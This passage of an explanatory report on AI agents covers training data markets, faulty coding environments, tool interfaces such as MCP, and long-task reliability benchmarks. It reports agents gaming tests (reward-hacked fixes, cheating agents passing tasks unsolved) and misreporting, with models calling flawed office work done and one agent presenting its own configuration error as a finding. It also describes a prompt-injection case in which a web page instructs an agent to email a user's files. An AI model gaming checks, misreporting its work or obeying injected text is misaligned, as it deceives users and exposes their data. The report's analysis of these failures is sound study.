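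Trajectories are also bought and sold. In China, a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan, according to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Model developers there have begun to test whether such data improves their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess.

Frontier labs keep their data private, so the public evidence about agent data is mostly about small open models. It can't show how much a model like Claude Fable 5.2 gained from any dataset or format. A lab that records trajectories in its own harness already has them in a single format, so ADP probably helps universities more than it helps Anthropic or OpenAI. The labs' spending suggests they consider good environments scarce and valuable.

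### How many environments are faulty?

A shared package can install and run correctly and still give the wrong score. The most thorough public audit, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examined SWE-Gym. It used Claude and GPT models to look for tests that required something the bug report didn't mention. For each suspect test, the models wrote a reasonable alternative fix and ran the test on it. The audit counted a fault only if the test rejected that fix.

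Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a test that rejected a correct fix. One task, from the data analysis library pandas, was to add a warning about an outdated feature. The task description doesn't give the warning's wording, but the test requires the exact sentence the original developers wrote. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording. Training on this task would therefore have rewarded the model for guessing or remembering the sentence.

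The opposite error was also common. About 26% of the distinct solutions that passed the tests were wrong, usually because they broke something the tests didn't cover. The models made these judgements, and the faults were confirmed by running code. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with 33 of 45 suspected test faults, so the exact shares are uncertain.

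Other audits counted different faults:

- *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860 command-line tasks with agents that had instructions to cheat. They found ways to pass 22% of the tasks without solving them.
- Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 runs from the training data of an open coding agent and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded.
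- OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅. It has since stopped using the benchmark.

The last result is also relevant to the ADP experiments, which relied on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's faults affect every model in a comparison, so they lower the scores more than they distort the rankings.

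#### Does fixing the faults help?

Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on either 512 original SWE-Gym tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 57.2% before training, 60.2% after training on the original tasks and 62.6% after training on the audited ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, training on the original tasks brought no improvement (53.8% before, 53.5% after), while training on the audited tasks raised the score to 56.2%. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged across both benchmarks, every run on the audited tasks gained more than any run on the original ones.

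Developers often use a simpler method, discarding tasks that a model never solves, but this gave no clear improvement over the original set. Although 74% of the unsolved tasks in the original sample had a test that rejected correct fixes, a task on which every attempt fails has no effect on GRPO anyway. The harmful faults were in tasks the model sometimes solved, which this method left in place. In those tasks, GRPO reinforced attempts based on a faulty test.

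Adding tests to catch wrong solutions made no detectable difference either. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong solutions that had passed, and the benchmarks' own tests can miss the same kinds of error. The full audit of the tests that reject correct fixes took a lot of computation, because models had to write and run alternative solutions for thousands of tests. When models were only asked to rate the tests, Claude's ratings matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%, but nobody has trained an agent on tasks selected that way.

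## What did common tool interfaces change?

Shared data formats help developers train models, while shared tool interfaces help at run time, when an agent has to send commands to the harness. Since 2023, these interfaces have largely ended the malformed commands that held up AutoGPT and have connected agents to thousands of outside services. They have done less to improve how well models use those services.

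### One tool call, as text and as data

Many early harnesses had the model write each command, such as one to run the tests in a file, as ordinary text in an agreed layout. EvalScope, an evaluation tool, still supports this for models that can't use a better method. The model may explain its reasoning, but must include exactly one marked block containing a shell command. A program called a parser finds the markers, copies the text between them and runs it.

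If the model omits a marker or writes two blocks, the parser can't determine what to run. The harness in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) sent back an error message and asked again until it received a valid reply. It then deleted all but the first error message so that repeated failures did not stay in the agent's context.

*Function calling*, which OpenAI added to its API in June 2023, replaces the agreed layout with structured data. The developer describes each tool in a *schema*, a formal list of the arguments it takes. For the test runner, the schema might require a file path, which must be text, and allow a time limit, which must be a whole number. The model has learned in training to respond to such descriptions with a typed call:

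`{"name": "run_tests", "arguments": {"path": "tests/test_dates.py", "time_limit": 60}}`

The provider's software separates the call from the rest of the reply and passes it to the harness. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, runs the tests, and adds their output to the context with a label that links it to the call. If the model had written "one minute" as the time limit, the check would have failed and the tests would not have run.

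### Blocking invalid tokens

A failed check still costs a retry. *Constrained decoding* prevents the error while the model is writing. For each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program keeps track of how far the call has got, works out which tokens could still lead to a valid one, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then scales up the rest:

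new probability = old probability / (sum of old probabilities of permitted tokens)

Suppose the schema requires a price to be a number, but the model would probably write it as text. It assigns a probability of 70% to an opening quotation mark, 20% to the digit 4, 5% to other digits and 5% to other tokens that don't fit. Only the digits are permitted, and they total 25%, so the probability of the 4 rises to 20 / 25, or 80%.

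*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constrained decoding, and on all 14 with it. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and constrained decoding corrected every price.

Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model wrote only the search call, and the constraint didn't change this because the schema accepted a single call. A slightly larger model made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

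The test was small, but the limit it illustrates applies to any model. A schema can require an email address but can't check that it belongs to the right person. When GPT-4-delegate researched a stranger with the same name as its target, a typed search call would have passed every check. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compared several constrained decoding programs and found that the method also can't enforce every schema reliably. Capable models need constrained decoding less. The largest of Chavan's five models produced valid output on every task without it.

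### Special commands or a plain shell?

Yang and colleagues thought language models, like people, needed software designed for them. A Linux shell has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file, and gives no feedback after a bad edit. SWE-agent's harness added a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editing command that rejected changes with syntax errors. Its search command listed at most 50 results, and displayed a request for a narrower query if there were more.

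The researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo with different versions of the interface on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from SWE-bench:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain shell, no worked example in the prompt | 7.3% |
| Plain shell | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent without the editing command | 10.3% |
| SWE-agent with search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| SWE-agent with whole files shown | 12.7% |
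| SWE-agent without search commands | 15.7% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% |

With a worked example in both prompts, the interface raised the success rate from 11.0% to 18.0%. If the interface had no effect, a gap that large would occur about one time in seventy. The tests of search commands suggest that tools copied from those made for people can work badly for agents. When the agent could step through matches one by one, as in a text editor, it tended to look at every match and use up its budget. It solved fewer tasks than it did with no search commands, though that difference could be due to chance.

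Later models have needed much less help. The SWE-agent team later wrote a harness of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. According to the project's page, *mini-swe-agent*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. SWE-bench now uses this harness to compare models on equal terms. In *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, the software company Bloop reports that it also got its best results with Claude 4 Sonnet after removing its custom tools.

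SWE-bench Verified is a different test set from SWE-bench Lite, and the 74% doesn't show what Gemini 3 Pro would have scored with SWE-agent's commands. But a model that can print a selected part of a file has little use for a special viewer. Training also gives familiar tools an advantage. Bloop kept two tools in its agent, both of which Anthropic had trained the model to use.

### Structured calls or code?

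An agent that wants the cheapest of 20 hotels can make 20 typed calls and compare the results itself, or write a short Python program that checks all 20 in a loop and prints the lowest price. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these approaches on 82 tasks that typically needed several calls to several tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of them when it acted by writing code, 53.7% with commands in a text format and 52.4% with structured calls in JSON. It also took about two fewer turns per task with code.

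Code was the best format for 12 of the 17 models tested. The open models of the time solved at most 16% of the tasks in any format, so the choice of format made little practical difference for them. Code had no clear advantage on tasks that needed only one tool call, which suggests that the gain came mainly from loops and storing results for later use.

Since then, the two formats have largely merged. The current version of mini-swe-agent sends each shell command as a typed call, so the harness can check the format and the model can still write any program. Code has also kept its advantage on long tasks with newer models, as GPT-5.2's results on the office tasks of Zeng and colleagues showed.

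### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling standardises how a model asks for a tool, but a developer still has to connect each tool to the application. Connecting M applications to N services can take M × N separate integrations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces this to M + N because each application and each service only has to support the protocol once. With 20 applications and 500 services, that means 520 implementations instead of 10,000. As with the Agent Data Protocol, this comparison overstates the saving, since nobody would have built all 10,000 integrations.

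#### From the model to the service and back

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The *host* is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It manages the conversation with the model and asks for the user's consent when necessary. A *server* is a program that offers tools, on the user's computer or over the internet. The host creates a separate *client* to communicate with each server.

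If a user asks what is in tomorrow's calendar, the process goes like this:

1. The client asks the calendar server for a list of its tools, and receives a name, a description and a schema for each.
2. The host puts this list into the model's context.
3. The model writes a typed call to a tool such as `find_events`, with tomorrow's date as the argument.
4. The host passes the call to the calendar's client, which sends it to the server as a request with the method `tools/call`.
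5. The server looks up the events and returns them, and the host adds them to the context.

In the first step, called *discovery*, an application using MCP receives the list of tools while it is running. With function calling alone, a developer writes that list into the application. Discovery therefore lets an agent use a service that its developers have never heard of.

The server receives only the request, while the host keeps the rest of the conversation, and one server can't inspect another. Until 2026, a server also had to store each client's session, which made large services awkward to run. In the version released that July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request contains all the information needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. If a tool needs the user's confirmation, the server returns a question and the client repeats the call with the answer. The database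 company Supabase wants to use this to check with users before running a query that would delete data.

#### Who runs it and who uses it

In December 2025, Anthropic transferred control of MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that the protocol's rules now guarantee developers at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. The next version is due on 30 March 2027.

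The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 49 member organisations to 310 in its first year, according to its *AAIF Turns One*. The MCP software kits have had more than 5 billion downloads, including 4.5 billion in the past year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems often fetch the same package again each time they build a program. In a survey of the foundation's members, 89% of respondents said they were using or evaluating MCP, but organisations that join such a foundation are likely to be interested in MCP already. Still, MCP has clearly become the usual way to connect agents to outside services, with no comparable rival.

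The foundation also looks after three standards for other purposes. Agent2Agent lets agents publish "cards" describing what they can do, so that other agents can find them and delegate tasks to them. AGENTS.md is a file where a software project keeps its instructions for coding agents. Agent Skills are folders of instructions, scripts and other material that an agent can open when it needs them for a specialised task.

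### What connected tools cost

Most hosts load the description of every tool before the user asks for anything. In a small test by the research firm AIMultiple, the tools of a single web-browsing server took up about 15,400 tokens in each call to the model, nearly twice the context window of the standard GPT-4 in 2023. An agent connected to thousands of tools would have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of descriptions.

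The Model Context Protocol's maintainers also acknowledge in a roadmap that models tend to select tools less well as the number of tools grows. An agent with access to email, a calendar and three document stores may have five tools called something like "search", which makes it harder for the model to pick the right one. The maintainers are working on a way for servers to show a few tools first and reveal more as they become relevant.

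#### Instructions in the results

The most serious problem is the safety risk of *prompt injection*. A tool's result enters the same context as the user's request, and models can't always distinguish the instructions they should follow from those they shouldn't. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. If the agent has an email tool and follows the instruction, its call will be valid, so neither a schema nor constrained decoding protects against the attack.

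MCP makes such attacks more dangerous by making tools easy to combine. One server may supply the planted text, another the private files and a third the means of sending them. The protocol stops servers from reading each other's data, but the model can still pass data between them. *Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 audit that found attackers could exploit even well-aligned models through MCP. A host can require the user's approval before anything leaves the computer, but users who see many such requests may stop reading them.

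#### When tools make answers worse

Song, Zhong and colleagues also tested whether models gave better answers with MCP tools. They connected six models, including GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, to 30 sets of tools for searching the web, Wikipedia and other sources. They then instructed the models to use the tools on 25 existing sets of exam questions, reasoning problems and short programming tasks.

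Accuracy fell by 9.5% on average. The decline was 1.4% on knowledge tasks, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on programming. The worst drop was Qwen-2.5's, from 0.79 to 0.38 on a set of basic Python problems. A few scores rose, including GPT-4's on one set of mathematics problems, from 0.39 to 0.65. The models also processed between 3 and 237 times as many input tokens.

These tasks did not need tools. A question about a self-contained Python function includes everything needed to answer it, so a web search can only add distractions. The study therefore measures the harm done by unnecessary information, and is weak evidence about tasks that are impossible without a tool. The models are also old now, but the result is still a good reason to avoid connecting an agent to everything available or telling it to use tools whether or not it needs them.

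### Calling tools through code

A year after publishing MCP, Anthropic proposed reducing some of these costs by letting agents call MCP tools from programs. In its example, an agent has to copy a sales meeting transcript from Google Drive into the customer database Salesforce. With ordinary calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once when the agent reads it and again when it writes the transcript into the second call. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make mistakes in copying.

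When an agent calls tools through code, it writes a few lines that fetch the transcript and pass it straight on. The tool descriptions are stored as files, and the agent opens only the two it needs. Anthropic puts the total at 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000, though this is an illustration rather than an average. AIMultiple measured a smaller but still large saving on its web-browsing tasks, where an agent using code needed 165,000 input tokens instead of 771,000 but wrote 2.2 times as much output. Both methods completed every task, so the change saved money without improving the results.

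The method may also reduce the other risks, since text that the model never reads can't confuse it or give it instructions. But running programs written by an agent requires a secure, isolated environment, which direct tool calls don't need.

Some developers skip MCP. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, no longer uses it with coding agents and finds ordinary command-line programs more effective (Willison (2025), in *Code execution with MCP*). An agent with a shell can look up how to use a program when it needs to, so its context doesn't have to include every option from the start. This approach suits a developer's own computer better than an application for office workers, who may not want to give an agent a shell.

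### Using the screen

Many programs have no MCP server and no useful commands, but an agent can still operate them as a person would. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at the position (300, 540), and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. The software's makers do not need to cooperate. OpenAI's Universe used the same interface in 2016, with agents that had to learn by trial and error what a button was.

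The best-known test of this skill is *OSWorld* (2024), a set of 369 tasks in real desktop programs. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer, and a script checks the result. The best model at release completed 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that by September 2026, the developers of several leading models had reported scores above the human level on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

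*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is much harder than the original. Agents average more than 250 steps per task, up from fewer than 30, and most tasks involve moving information between several programs. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes.

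Such scores can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because a benchmark may give credit for partly finished work. On another desktop test, *OpenComputer* (2026), GPT-5.4 earned 88.4% of the available credit but fully completed only 68.3% of the tasks. Skill on one benchmark also may not carry over to another. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small open model, had a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld but completed 5.7% of the tasks on *OpenComputer*.

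The leading models can now operate common office programs through the screen with few problems. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading something on the page, and usually reported the work as done anyway.

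Artificial Analysis also gave the models code tools for the same tasks. With these tools, the models scored about two points higher, at a half to a third of the cost. When software can be controlled with code, using the screen therefore mostly costs more for nearly the same result. The advantage of using the screen is that it also works on software that code can't control.

### Wider reach or greater ability?

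An agent connected to a calendar can answer questions that it could not answer through intelligence alone, but it still has to recognise when to check the calendar. Song, Zhong and colleagues tested whether models recognise when to use a tool, using 160 requests that required current or obscure information, such as today's weather. The right tools were available, but the prompts did not mention them. GPT-4 called a suitable tool in its first reply to 10% of the requests, Claude 4 to 38%, and Llama 4 to all of them. After a second message from the user, the figures for GPT-4 and Claude 4 rose to 34% and 86%.

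Gains in agents' ability are clearest where the interface has stayed the same. OSWorld agents still see a screen and use a mouse and keyboard, but the best score has risen from 12% to above the human score. With a plain shell, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro later solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified. The two sets differ in difficulty, but hardly enough to explain that gap. By comparison, when only the interface changed, GPT-4 Turbo gained 7 points from SWE-agent's commands and about 21 from acting through code.

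Common interfaces may have indirectly improved models' abilities by giving developers a stable set of actions to train them on. Claude 4 Sonnet did well with Bloop's two remaining tools partly because Anthropic had trained it to use them. Such improvements show up in the model's score, and it is hard to say how much the model would have improved without a common interface.

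## What can agents do reliably now?

Common interfaces give agents access to most workplace software, but do not make them reliable. The best agents of late 2026 can complete tasks that take a person about a week, if the goal is clear and a program can check the result. They do much worse when a person has to judge the result.

### METR's longer tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included new tasks of up to 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with at most 30 hours in METR's previous suite. They found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The central estimate implies tenfold growth in a year, and the interval allows anything from about fivefold to fiftyfold. On the previous suite, METR had found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new estimate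 of about 110 days falls between the two, so the trend shows little sign of slowing.

Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Checking how long such tasks take people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that paying two specialists to attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, fifty 200-hour tasks would cost more than six million dollars.

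Agents did less well on the costlier tasks in METR's update, and showed worse judgement than experts when feedback was slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers graded. The staff reportedly considered none of these designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with METR's rating of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on this task. That rating is still an improvement on a year earlier, when models were "clearly below the bar".

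Training probably explains part of why agents do better on checkable tasks than on tasks that need judgement. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt within minutes, and no program can quickly score the choice of a research direction. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that need judgement to remain difficult to establish.

### Agents on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks from the company's own staff without help. For tasks rated at two to four hours, the rate was 23% in March and 46% in October.

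Those figures suggest a 50% time horizon of roughly two to three hours on OpenAI's real work, far shorter than the working-week horizon on METR's tasks. The rate of improvement may be similar, though. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. If each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by 0.55, as in the earlier logistic curve example, the horizon grew by about 1.7 doublings, or one every four months.

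Success also depended heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference systems, the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Checking a training run means comparing measurements with expected values, and mistakes are easy to correct. A change to an inference system has to work with a lot of existing code without slowing the system down.

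#### The gap at 80% success

The difference between benchmarks and real work is larger at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated 80% horizon for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the estimates use the index scores of the same models that the companies tested.

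An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is surprisingly short for agents with a 50% horizon of two hours or more. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while at OpenAI it seems to be at least ten times shorter. Impossible tasks could produce such a gap, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are impossible because a file is missing or the idea can't work, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. METR removes the broken tasks it finds in its suite, but nobody removes impossible requests from those that researchers make during a working day.

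Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The evidence that they overestimate is good, at least for a user who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five. The evidence that the gap is growing is less certain, because it depends on a few months of data and on converting index scores into hours. Also, OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled over a period that includes those months.

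METR had already found signs of the same gap. In its original study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which lack the clean structure of a benchmark. Later, their performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still need rewriting before a project's maintainers would accept it.

#### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

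Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the round published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements.

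Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that an agent can do 65% of the work unaided. The requirements the agents met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into practical experiments.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. No error message would have revealed the mistake, so the agent needed to be sceptical enough to ask why so many answers were missing. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

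Epoch has since tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, even though those two have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The test slightly understates what agents can do, because Epoch removes tasks that agents have mastered. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so that task was dropped, and Epoch now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect agents to take over work one task at a time, as their output on each becomes good enough that nobody has to repair it. Until then, an unfinished product can still save time, but a person has to find its mistakes.

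### Does an agent succeed every time?

As METR found with GPT-5, an agent may always solve about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solve another third and vary on the rest. If it solves the varying tasks half the time, its average is still 50%, but four attempts at one task turn out very differently from four coin tosses:

| Result of four attempts at one task | GPT-5's pattern | Independent 50% chances |
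|---|---|---|
| All succeed | 35% | 6% |
| Some succeed | 29% | 88% |
| All fail | 35% | 6% |

The first figure is 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/16), or about 35%. The tasks that GPT-5 always solves contribute a third, and those it solves only sometimes add about 2 percentage points.

This pattern makes a trial run informative. After one success, the agent has an 83% chance of succeeding at the same task again, and after three successes in a row the chance is 94%. After one failure, a second attempt has only a 17% chance of working. A company that wants to automate a recurring job can therefore learn a lot from a few trials, but someone with a single hard task gains little by running the agent again after it fails.

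However, METR's repeated attempts all started from the same files and instructions. A monthly sales report has new data each month, so an agent that handled January's figures four times may still fail in February if someone renames a column.

Other models show the same clustering as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's results for 26 models, up to Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all had the same result. They calculated that this figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and each model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. That 60% already allows for tasks that are very easy or very hard for a given model, so the remaining 23 points reflect something about particular models and tasks that human time doesn't capture. For instance, a model might know one software library well and misunderstand another.

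Tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect are worth delegating only at success rates of 98% or more, according to a METR researcher's note on the limits of time horizons (METR). The researcher also explains why a longer horizon may not save a proportionate amount of human work. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

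### How success falls as tasks get longer

In 2025, Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way agents fail at long tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, its success rate declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, halving over every additional time horizon:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. This is the same idea as the formula for compounding errors, with hours in place of steps.

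Gus Hamilton later reanalysed METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change as the task gets longer:

P(success) = 0.5^((t / h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls with length, so an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each later hour. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two models predict:

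| Task length | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Declining failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 93% | 87% |
| 20 hours | 71% | 65% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 6% | 16% |
| 400 hours | 0.1% | 3% |

If an agent's failure rate declines during a task instead of staying constant, the agent does better on tasks beyond its horizon but worse on short ones. The choice of failure-rate model therefore matters for both month-long projects and small jobs that must be done without mistakes. For a 98% success rate, the longest task would be about 70 minutes with a constant rate and only 15 minutes with a declining one (κ = 0.7).

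The two models fit the data about equally well, because they differ most on very long tasks, where there have been few measurements. The gap between 50% and 80% horizons offers some further evidence. If the rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original evaluation, so its 80% horizon should have been about 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The lower figure matches a κ of about 0.67. Ord now thinks Hamilton is probably right that the rate declines.

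The evidence is weaker than it looks because METR infers the 80% horizon from a two-parameter curve fitted to all of an agent's results, rather than measuring it separately. METR notes that better performance on very hard tasks can therefore even lower the estimated 80% horizon.

A declining failure rate also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. If half of an agent's tasks carry a constant 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 1%, the overall failure rate in the first hour is 5.5%. By the twenty-first hour, most of the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the overall rate has fallen to 2.2%, although neither underlying rate has changed. The clustering in METR's repeated attempts suggests that these differences between tasks are large.

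The cost of retrying also depends on whether the failure rate is constant. At four times the agent's horizon, a success would take an average of 16 attempts with a constant failure rate and about six with κ at 0.7, if attempts were independent. But if the agent can never solve some of those tasks, retrying them won't help. A person also has to check each attempt unless a program can do it, and for long tasks this may cost more than the computation.

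Users who check an agent's work also have to catch work that only appears finished. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking, but most users have no such reviewers. Even a low rate of cheating matters to someone who delegates many tasks. If an agent cheated independently in 5% of its tasks, a user who delegated 20 tasks would have a 64% chance of getting at least one dishonest result. Such a result is harder to deal with than an ordinary failure because it looks like a success.

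### How good is the time horizon as a measure?

Almost every claim about agents' progress on long tasks relies on METR's method. Two analyses from late 2026 tested its assumptions, one looking at how the time humans take on a task relates to its difficulty, and the other at how accurate those times are.

#### Is a longer task always harder?

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, called a spline, that can be steep in some places and flat in others:

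log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Each model has its own ability, α, but all models share the slope β and the curve f. In a fuller version, the researchers also estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and accounted for the tendency of related tasks to be hard for the same models.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for agents. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

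To check whether the flat stretch was noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curves to four groups at a time and predicted the results on the fifth. The new curves were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

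Surprisingly, this does not undermine METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's ability score without converting it into hours, and the result was almost identical to METR's curve. METR's numbers may therefore be best read as a scale of ability on software tasks, with hours as approximate labels. The researchers do not dispute the exponential growth, and their method does not use release dates.

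Their warning about the future is more serious. METR's tasks took at most 30 hours at the time of their analysis, and the relationship between task length and difficulty may not stay a straight line beyond that. If a 100-hour task is hardly harder for an agent than a 40-hour one, horizons will appear to jump. They will appear to stall if long tasks bring new difficulties, such as coordinating with other people. METR's new tasks of up to 200 hours need the same kind of check.

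The time a task takes a human predicts AI success less well outside software. It was a poor guide in METR's tests of video understanding and, in other researchers' work, on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, and METR's researcher did not know why. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

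#### How accurate are the human times?

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, even though it may rest on one or two successful attempts or on an estimate. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the tasks as having no usable measurement. ErnestScribbler recalculated the time horizons with this uncertainty included.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a stated horizon of 12 hours could then have a true horizon of about 5 or 28 hours.

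Failed human attempts are another source of doubt. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Both choices are defensible, and including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, equivalent to less than two months of progress at the current rate.

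ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older ones. Progress would then be faster than METR reports. Progress could also be slower than reported, because most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, which may be too high.

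### The sceptics of 2025

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. By the summer, critics had good reasons to doubt his prediction.

Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, argued that agents have a fundamental problem because language models imitate the words people use when they do a task, without understanding what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry. Agents take many steps and can make a mistake at each one, so errors eventually accumulate. Marcus cited a bookkeeping test in which errors grew over a year of account data, and a simulated company in which agents failed at up to 70% of some types of task. He argued that larger models would not help much, since the returns from scaling were diminishing, and that reliable agents would need a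 different design that combined neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world.

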